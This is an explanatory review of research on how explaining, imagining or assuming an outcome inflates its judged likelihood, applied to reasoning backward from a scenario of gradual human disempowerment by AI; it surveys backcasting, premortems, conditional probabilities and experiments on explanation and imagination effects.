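# Explanation, imagination and hindsight effects in reasoning back from human disempowerment

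## What is backward scenario reasoning, and which errors of judgement could affect it?

Backward scenario reasoning means assuming that a future state has come about and working back to the steps that produced it. Planners use it to find routes to a future they want, and project teams use it to look for weaknesses in a plan. People worried about artificial intelligence (AI) can use it to ask how humans might lose control of their own institutions, starting from the assumption that they already have. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who explain or imagine a possible outcome often judge it more likely afterwards, and that people who learn how something turned out often come to see the result as nearly inevitable. Someone who reasons back from an assumed end state explains it, usually imagines it, and temporarily treats it as settled, so they may end up thinking it more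 likely than the evidence warrants.

Forecasting runs in the other direction, from present conditions to what will follow from them. In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) did both for a Danish region. They began with the end state, a Region of Zealand that runs entirely on its own renewable energy in 2050, and asked what that would take. As part of the answer, they projected that energy demand would rise from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 187 in 2050 if nobody acted to restrain it. They estimated that local renewable sources could supply about 129 petajoules, so the region can reach the goal only by making large savings, which could bring demand down to 75. The figure of 187 is a prediction, whereas the need for savings is a condition of reaching the goal and holds however likely the goal is.

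### Backcasting and the premortem

Backcasting is backward scenario reasoning used in planning, and it grew out of energy policy. According to *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024), the American energy analyst Amory Lovins wrote of "backward-looking analysis" in 1977, and the Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. *Energy backcasting* (Robinson, 1982) proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how to meet them. *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (Robinson, 1990) extended the method to environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. In a passage that Damsø and colleagues quote, Robinson defined backcasting by its concern with how people can attain desirable futures, rather than with which futures are likely. The analyst sets objectives and targets, describes the present system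 and the outside factors that affect it, builds scenarios that connect the two, and studies their impacts, without estimating the probability of the end state.

Researchers in futures studies routinely keep these questions apart. Kishita and colleagues describe a widely used classification in which predictive scenarios concern what will happen, explorative scenarios concern what can happen, and normative scenarios concern how to reach a target. Likelihood belongs to the predictive kind, and backcasting is normative. They add that the endpoint may be undesirable, in which case the planner presumably wants to know which routes to block. Older practical advice from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also bears on the disempowerment case. It tells officials who want to use backcasting to identify the range of potential futures first, in a separate exercise. Backcasting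 starts from one future and does not itself identify the others.

The psychologist Gary Klein invented the premortem, an exercise in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and lists the reasons. McDermott (2023) remembers Klein using it unannounced in a project meeting at Klein's own company some twenty years earlier, before the article that made it well known. That article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), describes the steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons alone. They take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has them all, and the project manager then strengthens the plan. In a session at one very large company, an executive explained the "failure" of a billion-dollar sustainability project by saying that interest had waned when the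 chief executive retired. In another session, about software for military air-campaign planners, a team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention.

Klein's aim was to find risks early and to make it safe for people with doubts to speak. The exercise uses prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Klein credits a 1989 study with showing that this makes people 30% better at identifying reasons for future outcomes. The figure doesn't measure how well they judge the likelihood of those outcomes. The team doesn't have to estimate the probability of failure, so if people leave gloomier than the facts justify, the damage is probably small, and Klein counts it as a benefit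 that the exercise tempers overcommitted people. Undue pessimism is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is and how much to spend on preventing it.

### The end state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize it. On this account, economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI becomes the cheaper or better substitute, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, and they need people less. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive or content. Losses in one system spread to the others, since economic power buys political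 influence and political power shapes culture. The process ends with humans "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and the loss is effectively irreversible. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which humans may stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Human disempowerment here means the end state, a lasting condition in which people no longer have meaningful influence over the economy, culture and government.

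Most of that argument runs forward, from present incentives to their results. A reader can reverse it by assuming the final condition and asking what led to it. The psychological worry comes from this reversal.

### Four effects, and why none fits exactly

A focal outcome, or focal hypothesis, is the one possibility that psychologists ask people to explain, imagine or assume. People show the explanation effect when they judge an outcome more likely after explaining how it could happen. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) call this explanation bias and trace it to a 1977 experiment in which people read psychiatric case histories and explained why a patient might later have done a particular thing. The explainers knew that the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely than others did. Researchers often follow up with counterexplanation, in which people explain how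 a different outcome could have come about, to see whether the effect shrinks.

The imagination effect is a similar rise in the judged probability of a future event after people imagine it happening. They need not give any causes. In practice, imagining and explaining overlap because a vivid scenario usually includes causes, and Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) treats them together.

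Imagination inflation originally referred to an effect on memory, though some writers use the term for the imagination effect. Garry, Manning, Loftus and colleagues (1996), in *Imagination inflation*, had people imagine childhood events, such as breaking a window, and found that some became more confident that the events had happened to them. They may have confused a recent mental image with an old memory. That explanation doesn't apply to an event in 2050, because nobody has memories of it and there is not yet a fact about whether it happened.

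Creeping determinism is the tendency to see reported outcomes, which people take to be facts, as "relatively inevitable". Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, coined the phrase after finding that readers who learned how a historical episode ended rated that ending as more probable than readers who did not. Creeping determinism is a form of hindsight bias, in which knowing an outcome distorts what people think was likely, foreseeable or believed before it. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into misremembering one's own earlier prediction ("I said it would happen"), thinking the event was inevitable ("It had to happen") and thinking one could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Creeping determinism is mainly the second of these. According to Bernstein and colleagues (2016), all forms of hindsight bias involve difficulty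 setting aside privileged information when trying to reason as if one lacked it.

A person reasoning back from disempowerment knows that it has not occurred, so they have no knowledge of the outcome to set aside, and the task does not depend on memory. The explanation and imagination effects are the closest match to this case because they concern events that may yet happen. But explaining how an event might happen is a weaker commitment than assuming that it did. Most of the experiments also used small, well-defined events, such as a patient's later behaviour or the result of a match, whereas disempowerment is a diffuse condition of a whole civilisation with no past cases to compare it with.

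Still, there are reasons to expect some carry-over. Koehler argued in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, which would include backward scenario reasoning. Fischhoff also mentions five experiments in which changing when the possible outcomes were set made no difference to how likely people thought they were, so the future setting may not matter much by itself. It is still uncertain whether supposing an outcome affects people's thinking in the same way as believing it.

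### Probabilities of states and of paths

A probability can also be written as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. Odds are useful here because the same change in odds can move a probability by many percentage points or by few, depending on where a person starts. In Fischhoff's data, reporting an outcome roughly doubled its odds. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, one of 10% to 18%, and one of 1% to just under 2%. An effect of that size would therefore be easy to see in someone who already thought disempowerment as likely as not, but almost invisible on a percentage scale in someone who thought it very unlikely, even though that person's probability would rise by a larger proportion.

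A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Write D for the state of disempowerment and R for some route to it. Then P(D) is the probability of the state, and P(R | D) is the probability that the route was R, given that the state came about. Multiplying them gives the probability that both occur:

P(D and R) = P(D) × P(R | D)

Kulveit and colleagues quote a forecast that shows the difference. The AI researcher Andrew Critch put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI, in a way that leads to extinction, at 50%, and placed 80% of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The 80% is conditional on the scenario happening at all, so the probability that it happens in that decade is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. A sceptic who gives the whole scenario 1% can consistently accept Critch's 80% and arrive at 0.8%. Working back from the end state can therefore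 teach people a good deal about timing and routes without changing P(D).

Swapping the two terms of a conditional probability also changes its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of disempowerment, P(D), is 10% and the probability that AI does most paid work, P(R), is 60%. Suppose also that P(R | D) is 90%, since disempowerment without mass automation is hard to picture. The probability of disempowerment given mass automation, P(D | R), is then 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 15%, so mass automation usually doesn't lead to disempowerment. Someone who works backward starts with the 90%, and can easily feel that mass automation must lead to disempowerment because it fits that outcome so well.

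### Why the experiments need a comparison group

No one can look up the correct probability of a unique event. Fischhoff gives the example of nuclear war in the 1960s. Nobody can prove that an estimate of 7% was wrong, and only an estimate of 100% has been refuted, because no such war happened. So if a person works back from disempowerment and then gives it a 30% chance, researchers can't tell from that figure whether it is biased. They have to find out what the person would have said without the exercise.

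Researchers can ask the same people before and after the task, or they can give the task to one group and not to another. Roese and Vohs describe both designs in hindsight research. Asking the same people twice is risky without a comparison group, because answers drift. When it announced the childhood-memory study, the University of Washington (1997) reported that 24% of those who imagined breaking a window became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who had not imagined it. Across all eight events, the figures were 34% and 25%. A researcher who had tested only the imaginers would have attributed the whole 34% to imagination, even though 25% of the other group became more confident without it.

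The comparison group also has to see the same material. Fischhoff's readers all had the same short account of events, and the groups differed only in whether a final sentence gave the ending. A fair test on disempowerment would assign people at random, give everyone the same facts about AI, and ask only some of them to assume the end state and explain it. If the others read nothing, the groups' estimates might differ only because one group had learned something new about AI, which is a good reason to change an estimate.

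## Does explaining a possible outcome make it seem more likely?

Explaining a possible outcome usually makes it seem more likely. In experiments that allow an estimate in percentage points, people who explained an outcome, or read an explanation of it, rated it roughly 10 to 15 points more likely than people who did neither. Those figures come from questions on which people started near 50%, and people with a firm stake in the answer hardly changed their estimates. Most of the evidence comes from decades-old studies of small groups of American students.

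In 1977, Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz reported the first demonstration that explaining a possible outcome makes it seem more likely, in the case-history experiment mentioned earlier. Some participants explained why a psychiatric patient might later have committed suicide, and others why a patient might have contributed to the Peace Corps, the American overseas volunteer programme. The effect appeared with both outcomes, so it can't be due only to the gloom of thinking about suicide. Hirt and Markman's summary of the experiment gives the direction of the shift but no group sizes or percentages, so estimates of its size have to come from later work.

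Researchers later reported the effect in other areas. In one experiment that Hirt and Markman describe, people explained why they might succeed at an anagram task they had not yet tried, and then rated their chances of success higher. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people only to imagine the result of a presidential election.

Participants may take the task itself as a hint. If a psychologist hands someone a case history and asks why the patient might have committed suicide, that person could reasonably suspect that the history contains warning signs. In the next experiments, the researchers largely addressed this problem by telling participants that the conclusion had been chosen at random.

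### Explanations that outlast the evidence

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested whether people give up a belief once they learn that the evidence for it was worthless. They showed 60 Stanford undergraduates information about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including each one's answers to five problems that offered a risky and a cautious course of action. For half of the students the successful firefighter preferred risk, and for the other half caution. Every student wrote a page explaining the link between that preference and success.

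Forty of the 60 then learned that the researchers had made up either the firefighters' success or their answers, had assigned the direction of the link at random, and did not know the true relationship. Another ten students, the baseline group, never learned which firefighter had succeeded. Everyone estimated how often superior and inferior firefighters would pick the risky option on five new problems.

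The baseline students expected the better firefighters to pick the risky option more often, by 19 percentage points. Students who had explained why risk-takers succeed put the difference at 32 points, even after they learned that the evidence was bogus. Those who had explained the opposite put it at about minus 6, so they expected the better firefighters to be slightly more cautious. In discussions afterwards, the students could describe the correction accurately and none doubted it, but they still thought the link they had examined was the right one. One student who had seen the risk-favouring version warned the researchers that it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

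All the students in that experiment wrote explanations, so it can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of seeing the cases. To separate them, Anderson and colleagues ran a second experiment with 60 students in six groups of ten. All the students saw the firefighter cases, but only two groups wrote an explanation. When the researchers left the evidence uncorrected, students who had seen the risk-favouring cases and those who had seen the caution-favouring cases ended up 81 points apart on the new problems. Learning that the cases were fictitious cut the gap to 36 points among students who had not written an explanation, but only to 68 among those who had written one before learning this.

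That looks like a very large effect of explaining, but averages from groups of ten are unstable. In the first experiment, which used almost the same materials, students who explained the link and then learned the truth ended up only 37 points apart. In the second experiment, the effect of explaining was not statistically significant by itself on one of the other two measures. The numbers are also expected differences in how often firefighters take risks, not probabilities, so we can't use them to work out how many points an explanation adds to the probability people give an event.

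The students' written answers suggest why the correction had so little effect. Some gave a general cause, such as a good firefighter's willingness to face danger to rescue people. Others only restated that the successful candidate had chosen more of the risky options. In the first experiment, students who gave a general cause held on to their belief more strongly after the correction. The second experiment found a weaker link in the same direction that was not significant, but only 20 students had written explanations. Anderson and colleagues proposed that a causal account becomes independent of the facts that prompted it, so a student who learns that the two firefighters were invented can still believe that rescuers need courage.

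Holding on to the belief is not always a mistake. The authors accept that a false case can lead someone to think of a real mechanism or remember real evidence they had neglected. But they reply that chance alone determined which way each student moved. The true relationship can't be both more positive and more negative than the students would otherwise have thought, so at least some of them must have moved in the wrong direction.

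The students in both experiments at first believed the cases were real, but someone reasoning back from an imagined future has no such cases. Anderson and Kellam (1992), in *Belief perseverance, biased assimilation, and covariation detection*, came closer to that situation by using a purely hypothetical explanation task to change people's beliefs about risk-taking and firefighting before showing them any data.

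The change can also last. According to Hirt and Markman, Anderson found in 1983 that people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it. This doesn't show whether the change would last for the months or years that a planning exercise might cover.

### Explaining the result of a football game

Sports are useful for studying this question because an upcoming game has clear possible outcomes and people can find evidence for either side. Markman and Hirt (2002), in *Social Prediction and the "Allegiance Bias"*, recruited 150 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. About a third were fans of Notre Dame's college football team, a third were fans of the University of Miami's, and the rest supported neither. The students spent 15 minutes reading about a game the two teams were due to play, including past results, rankings and statistics.

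One group of each kind predicted the result straight away. The others first had to imagine that the game was over and a particular team had won, and write down evidence that might explain the win or might have let someone anticipate it. The instructions reminded them that the game had not yet been played. This exercise in prospective hindsight is closer to backward scenario reasoning than the firefighter task is, because the students started with a future result and looked for what could have led to it.

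All the students then rated who would win the real game, on a scale from 1 (Miami will very probably win) to 13 (Notre Dame will very probably win), and predicted the score. Each figure below is the average for a group of about 17 students.

| | Explained a Notre Dame win | Explained nothing | Explained a Miami win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral students, rating | 9.27 | 7.50 | 6.06 |
| Notre Dame fans, rating | 9.71 | 8.68 | 9.13 |
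| Miami fans, rating | 6.00 | 6.38 | 5.94 |
| Neutral students, predicted Notre Dame lead | 5.80 | 2.50 | −3.25 |

Notre Dame was first in the national rankings and Miami seventh, so neutral students who explained nothing expected Notre Dame to win, by an average of 2.5 points. Those who had explained a Miami win in a short writing task expected Miami to win by just over 3. Explaining a Notre Dame win moved the predicted score toward Notre Dame, though that difference was only marginally significant. Stated confidence in the predictions did not differ between the groups.

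Explaining a win by either team did not significantly change the fans' predictions. Many fans resisted the exercise, writing weaker explanations for the rival's win and hedging them with words like "surprisingly". Of the 37 fans who had to explain a win by the rival, ten went on, unprompted, to write a detailed account of how their own team would win instead. Their resistance did not make them better forecasters, because Miami fans and Notre Dame fans still made opposite predictions from the same information.

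### Prior opinions, knowledge and timing

Two earlier football studies, which Markman and Hirt summarise, show that an impartial first impression can limit the bias from explaining, as a fan's existing opinion can. In 1983, Sherman, Zehner, Johnson and Hirt asked some people to form an impression of a game as they read about it and others to memorise the facts. Explaining a win for one team tilted what people remembered towards that team, but the predictions of those who had formed an impression showed little bias. They could presumably rely on a judgement they had already made, whereas the memorisers had to form one afterwards from whatever facts came to mind.

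Knowing a subject well is not enough to prevent the effect. Hirt and Sherman found in 1985 that people resisted it only if they knew football well, had formed an impression while reading, and had information that fitted easily with what they already knew. The later Wisconsin results are consistent with this. The neutral students averaged almost 8 out of 10 on a test of football knowledge, but explaining still changed their predictions. They had read the material expecting a memory test, and the earlier studies had found the strongest bias under that condition.

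The effect also depends on when people explain and how many outcomes they explain. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment by Anderson in which people again considered risk-taking and firefighting. Those who explained one relationship tended to believe in it more strongly than a control group did, even after learning that the data were fictional. Then explaining the opposite relationship reduced the bias but left some preference for the first. Another group described both possible relationships before seeing any data, which worked equally well. So explaining before seeing the evidence need not bias people if they explain both possibilities. Hirt and Markman later found that the second outcome needn't be the exact opposite of the first, as long as it is plausible.

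### The size of the effect in percentage points

Converting the football ratings to percentages requires an assumption, because the ends of the scale meant "very probably" rather than "certainly". If the ends stood for 10% and 90%, each step was worth nearly 7 percentage points. Explaining a Notre Dame win would then have raised the neutral students' probability of that result by about 12 points, and explaining a Miami win would have raised their probability of a Miami win by about 10. If the ends stood for 0% and 100%, the increases would be about 15 and 12 points.

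These shifts multiply the starting odds by between 1.5 and 1.9. The same multiplication would raise a 5% estimate to between 7 and 9%, but this extrapolation may not hold. The neutral students began near the middle of the scale and had good arguments available for both teams, and explaining may work differently on an event that people think improbable or find hard to explain.

### Newer experiments

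The 1977 case-history experiment appears to have no modern direct replication. The closest recent work that found an effect gave people explanations to read instead of asking them to write their own. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, recruited 130 English speakers online and showed them five claims, such as the claim that quarantines ended the Black Death. About half saw only the claims. The others also read a short explanation of each, for instance that uninfected people mostly stayed at home and that the rich fled to the country. Average confidence was 58.9% without the explanations and 70.0% with them, and was higher with the explanation for every claim. In a second experiment, with 52 people, the averages were 51.0% and 61.7%.

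An 11-point difference is close to the rough football estimate, but it may have another cause. The explanations contained information that the comparison group never saw, which could justify some of the extra confidence. In the second experiment, which presented the claims as conversations, participants also rated the speaker as more reliable when the speaker gave an explanation. Once Tešić and Hahn took those ratings into account, the explanation had no separate effect on confidence. In a later experiment, explanations made more difference when they came from a less reliable speaker. People may therefore treat a good explanation as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. This doesn't apply to someone who invents an explanation on request, but it could matter to people who read a scenario someone else wrote.

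The reasons given for a forecast can affect how people interpret it, even when it includes a numerical probability. In *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts*, Flugstad and Windschitl (2003) gave people a doctor's probability estimate for a hypothetical surgery. Readers became more optimistic when the doctor's reasons were positive. Asking people to repeat the stated probability might miss this change, because the change is in how likely the outcome feels to them.

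Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) found almost no effect in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*. They tested 112 online workers and then 166 psychology students on four published findings, including one about television and language delay in children. Some participants explained a result without knowing that it was the real one. Others learned the real result and explained it, and a third group read the result with a ready-made explanation. Munnich and colleagues preregistered their prediction, putting it on record before running the study. They expected the third group to be the least surprised by the findings and the most confident that repeating each study would give the same result.

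Among the online workers, the groups did not differ reliably in how confident they were that any of the four findings would repeat. Among the students, the groups differed on only one finding, where those who had read an explanation were less confident than those who had learned only the result and explained it themselves. The students who had read explanations were also slightly more surprised, on average, than those who had not been told the results, which is the opposite of the prediction.

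The study by Munnich and colleagues is a weak test of the effect that Ross and colleagues reported. Every participant either wrote or read an explanation of the real result, so there was no group without one. Everyone also explained an alternative result before giving ratings, which Munnich and colleagues suspect removed the bias they were looking for. A direct test would need to include a group that explains nothing and collect ratings before anyone considers an alternative.

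## Does imagining an outcome have the same effect?

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, but the effect looks smaller and less reliable than the effect of explaining it. American experiments from the late 1970s and 1980s found the effect for an election, crimes and diseases, and a later one found that imagining the same scene several times made it seem more plausible. A larger British experiment published in 2026 found no increase when students imagined achieving their own goals. In most of these experiments, people could also think of causes while they imagined the outcome, so it is hard to know what effect vividly picturing an outcome has by itself.

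### Elections, prizes and diseases

Before the American presidential election of 1976, Carroll had 97 undergraduates imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match, but it did not change their predictions of the team's record. Perhaps this is because people can picture a bowl game but have to work out a season's record from the fixtures.

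Carroll compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so the results show a difference between the groups but not how much imagining changed either group's predictions. Carroll thought the students were using the availability heuristic, judging how likely an outcome was by how easily it came to mind. If so, imagining an outcome could make it seem more likely even if they had no reasons to expect it. Carroll tested this by asking some students to explain the imagined outcome as well, and their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

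Carroll's experiment is the best evidence that imagining an outcome is enough without explaining it, but it isn't very strong. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, describe the election task as imagining circumstances under which a candidate might win. A student who pictures Carter sweeping the southern states on election night already has part of an explanation, so the students asked to imagine and those asked to explain may have done much the same thing. The experiment also divided 97 students among at least four combinations of candidate and task, which left about 24 or fewer in each. With groups that small, Carroll could easily have missed a moderate extra effect of explaining.

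Levi and Pryor (1987) took up this distinction in *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events*, comparing imagined outcomes with imagined reasons. Either can come to mind easily without the other. Someone may easily picture a candidate's victory speech but have no idea why voters would switch sides, or may think of many reasons without picturing the outcome. An experimenter who only says "imagine that Carter wins" doesn't control whether people picture the outcome or think of reasons for it.

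In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. In both cases, people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also asked homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and these homeowners were later more likely to subscribe than others who had only received information about the service. But subscribing is a choice, so imagining an evening of cable television could have made people want it more without changing their beliefs about any uncertain event. The same explanation could also apply to a 1983 experiment by Craig Anderson, one of the researchers behind the firefighter study. He found that the more often people imagined doing something, such as donating blood, the more likely they thought they were to do it.

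If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can picture it, an event they struggle to picture should start to seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this with an illness in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper). People who imagined catching the illness thought they were more likely to catch it when it was easy to picture and less likely when it was hard. So imagining an outcome doesn't always make it seem more likely. Human disempowerment is not easy to picture, and some people who try may end up thinking it less likely than before.

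### Going over the same scene several times

Szpunar and Schacter tested whether repeatedly imagining an event makes it seem more plausible. Thirty Boston University students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random into 90 sets of three. For each set, the students had 12.5 seconds to imagine something that could happen to them within the next five years and would make them feel good, bad or neither. The next day they went over half of the scenes three more times. After a short break they imagined all 90 again and rated how plausible each was, from 1 (very implausible) to 5 (very plausible).

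| Type of event | Plausibility after imagining it once that day | Plausibility after imagining it four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repetition made good and bad events seem more plausible, but the rise for neutral ones was not statistically significant. The bad events are the most relevant to reasoning about catastrophes. The students at first thought these less plausible than neutral events, and they had some grounds for this, because 15 of them later estimated that only 18% of their daily experiences over the next five years would be negative, against 44% neutral. By the fourth time, the difference in plausibility had disappeared, although the students had learned nothing new about their futures.

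The students rated plausibility rather than probability, because the researchers expected them to rate the likelihood of such specific scenes close to zero however often they imagined them. A person can find it plausible that a friend will borrow their phone next month and drop it, and still put the chance below 1%. Even after four rounds, the average bad event was rated below the middle of the scale. The students had also imagined every scene at least once the day before, so the experiment measures the effect of imagining something again, not for the first time.

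Repetition also doesn't seem to affect every kind of imagining about oneself in the same way. *Coming to Grips With the Past* (De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) found a different pattern when people repeatedly imagined how events in their own past could have gone otherwise.

### Students who imagined achieving their goals

Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, expected that imagining success would make people think it more likely. (The lead author is Rachel Anderson of the University of Hull, not the Craig Anderson of the firefighter study.) They analysed answers from 187 students, who each picked nine important goals and rated their likelihood of achieving them from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). One group of 46 then pictured a moment of success for each goal, such as walking across a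 stage to collect a degree, three times for 15 seconds each. The other groups imagined pleasant events unrelated to their goals, imagined neutral scenes, or searched arrays of letters for a tilted one. Everyone rated their goals again immediately afterwards, and once more after working on a jigsaw puzzle for ten minutes.

Immediately after the task, the groups' likelihood ratings did not differ reliably. After the jigsaw, the students who had pictured success rated their goals 0.31 points less likely than the students who had searched for letters. The researchers suggest that imagining success can substitute for achieving it and so reduce motivation.

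That late fall depends on a statistical adjustment. Students who found their task more emotional gave higher likelihood ratings, and the researchers subtracted this influence before comparing the groups. But picturing your own graduation is bound to be more emotional than looking for tilted letters (the average emotion ratings were 4.41 and 0.94 out of 6), so the adjustment probably removed part of the effect of imagining. At the study's estimate of 0.08 likelihood points per point of emotion, the difference in emotion corresponds to about 0.28 likelihood points. Adding this back reduces the fall from 0.31 to about 0.03. The same calculation for the ratings taken immediately after the task changes a difference of −0.10 to about +0.11. These rough figures suggest that imagining success hardly changed the ratings in either direction.

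Several differences could explain why the Boston students responded to imagining and the British students did not. Szpunar and Schacter made sure their scenes were new to the people imagining them, whereas the British students had chosen the goals that mattered most to them and had probably pictured many of them before. The British students also started out confident, with average ratings between 4.6 and 5.0 out of 6, which left less room for their ratings to rise. They presumably also knew a good deal that affected their chances, such as how their studies were going. In that respect they resemble the football fans, whose settled opinions barely changed when they explained a win by either team.

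The exercise also didn't make the goals more vivid. Students who had pictured success said afterwards that they could picture it no more clearly than the letter-searchers could. So the British result doesn't show that people can picture an outcome more vividly without thinking it more likely. In the Boston experiment, by contrast, the detail ratings of negative scenes rose from 2.75 to 3.52 with repetition.

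The short time allowed for each image is a weaker explanation. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues point out that Boland, Riggs and Anderson used an almost identical procedure in 2018 and found that generic positive events did come to seem more likely. With about 46 students in each group, the 2026 experiment could have missed a small effect. But its question was about likelihood, which is more relevant here, and its result is a reason to expect imagination to have less effect when people have already thought about an outcome at length. Someone who has worked on AI risk for years has probably pictured disempowerment many times, so one more exercise may affect them less than it would a newcomer.

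### Imagined childhood events

There are far more experiments on childhood memories, though they concern a different judgement. In the 1996 study that gave imagination inflation its name, Garry and colleagues showed 38 students a list of 40 childhood events. The students rated how confident they were that each event had happened to them, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did happen). Two weeks later, they imagined four of eight target events that they had thought unlikely. The researchers then pretended to have lost the original forms and asked the students to fill in the list again.

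The percentages given earlier, 34% with imagining and 25% without it, include any rise in confidence, however small. Large jumps were rare. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016), a review of such experiments, reports that confidence jumped to 8 for six of 112 imagined items and two of 119 items that the students had not imagined.

Pezdek and Eddy objected in 2001 that the whole effect was regression toward the mean. People's answers to vague questions vary from day to day, so a very low answer is often a little lower than that person's usual answer. If researchers ask the people who gave low answers again, their new answers will tend to be higher even if nothing has happened in between.

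Suppose 100 people are all about equally unsure whether they ever got stuck in a tree. On any given day, half of them answer 2 and half answer 4, by chance. A researcher selects the 50 who answered 2 and has them imagine the event. Two weeks later, these 50 split in the same way, with 25 answering 2 and 25 answering 4. Their average has risen from 2 to 3, even though imagining the event had no effect. If the researcher had selected the people who answered 4, their average would have fallen to 3.

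Pezdek and Eddy repeated the experiment with 43 students and 32 older adults. Low confidence ratings rose and high ones fell, whether or not people had imagined the events. Among events that started with low ratings, confidence rose by 1.13 points for imagined events and by 0.68 for the others. The difference of 0.45 was not statistically significant, so they concluded that imagination inflation was a statistical artefact.

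Pezdek and Eddy had set out four predictions to distinguish a real effect from regression. Garry and colleagues replied in the same year that all four had serious problems. Regression should raise the ratings of imagined and unimagined events equally, provided that both started equally low. It can therefore explain the rise of 0.68 for unimagined events, but not why imagined events rose further. That extra rise has to come from imagining or from chance, and 75 people were too few to tell which.

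Later experiments make chance an unlikely explanation. Brewin and Andrews found 19 data sets on imagined childhood events. Of the 17 that included a valid test, 11 showed a significant effect. They also examined confidence in the unimagined events in nine data sets that had a significant effect and reported averages. It rose in five and fell in four, whereas regression should have raised it in all nine. This check slightly favours imagination inflation, because an experiment is more likely to produce a significant difference when confidence in the unimagined events happens to fall.

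*Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. It is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. They mainly wanted to know whether people who distrust their own memory are more susceptible to the effect, and found that they are not, but their design also tests the effect itself. The 279 participants in Poland rated a list of childhood events, imagined three of six target events about a week later, and rated the list again about a week after that. The three events were chosen at random for each person, so regression toward the mean should have affected imagined and unimagined events equally.

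Confidence rose more for imagined events (0.74 points) than for the others (0.18 points), on the same scale of 1 to 8. The difference of 0.56 is not much larger than the 0.45 that Pezdek and Eddy had dismissed. But this study had almost four times as many people as theirs, so its result was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect is still small. A difference of 0.56 is 8% of the scale's length, or 8 percentage points if the ends stand for 0% and 100%. In 13 of the 14 sets for which Brewin and Andrews had before-and-after averages, imagining added a point or less and the average stayed in the lower half of the scale, so the participants still thought that the events had probably not happened.

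In the one exception, a study by Sharman and Barnier, confidence in imagined events rose from about 2 to about 5.5, while confidence in unimagined ones also rose sharply, to about 4. But the events included things like giving someone a gift for no special reason, which most people have done and forgotten, so imagining them may have brought back real memories. Mazzoni and Memon ruled this out by having people imagine a medical procedure that doctors had never carried out in the country where the participants grew up. Confidence that it had happened to them still rose, though by less than half a point.

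Mistaking an image for a memory probably accounts for some of the rise in confidence in these experiments. In two experiments by Marsh and colleagues, confidence rose reliably only when people imagined the event from the outside, as if watching themselves. Dudek and Polczyk note that people tend to recall old events from this viewpoint, so they could more easily mistake such an image for an old memory. They gave some of their own participants two aids for telling images from memories: instructions to imagine the events through their own eyes, and a questionnaire about how common such events were among Poles of their age. They also undermined some participants' trust in their own memory. Among the other participants, confidence in imagined events rose by 0.40 points with both aids and by 1.15 with neither. The aids made no reliable difference to those whose trust had been undermined, so this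 is only weak evidence that people were mistaking images for memories.

### How much a vivid picture does without reasons

The childhood experiments give little sign that vividness drives these effects. If it did, people who pictured more should have shifted more. In one experiment by von Glahn and colleagues, 60 students came up with zero, three or six details for the events they imagined. Confidence rose by between 0.21 and 0.30 points in all three cases, and fell slightly for events they had not imagined. In two experiments by Bays and colleagues, participants imagined some events once and others five times, and neither produced a significant effect on belief. Dudek and Polczyk measured how vividly participants could generally picture things, and those with the most vivid imagery were no more susceptible than anyone else.

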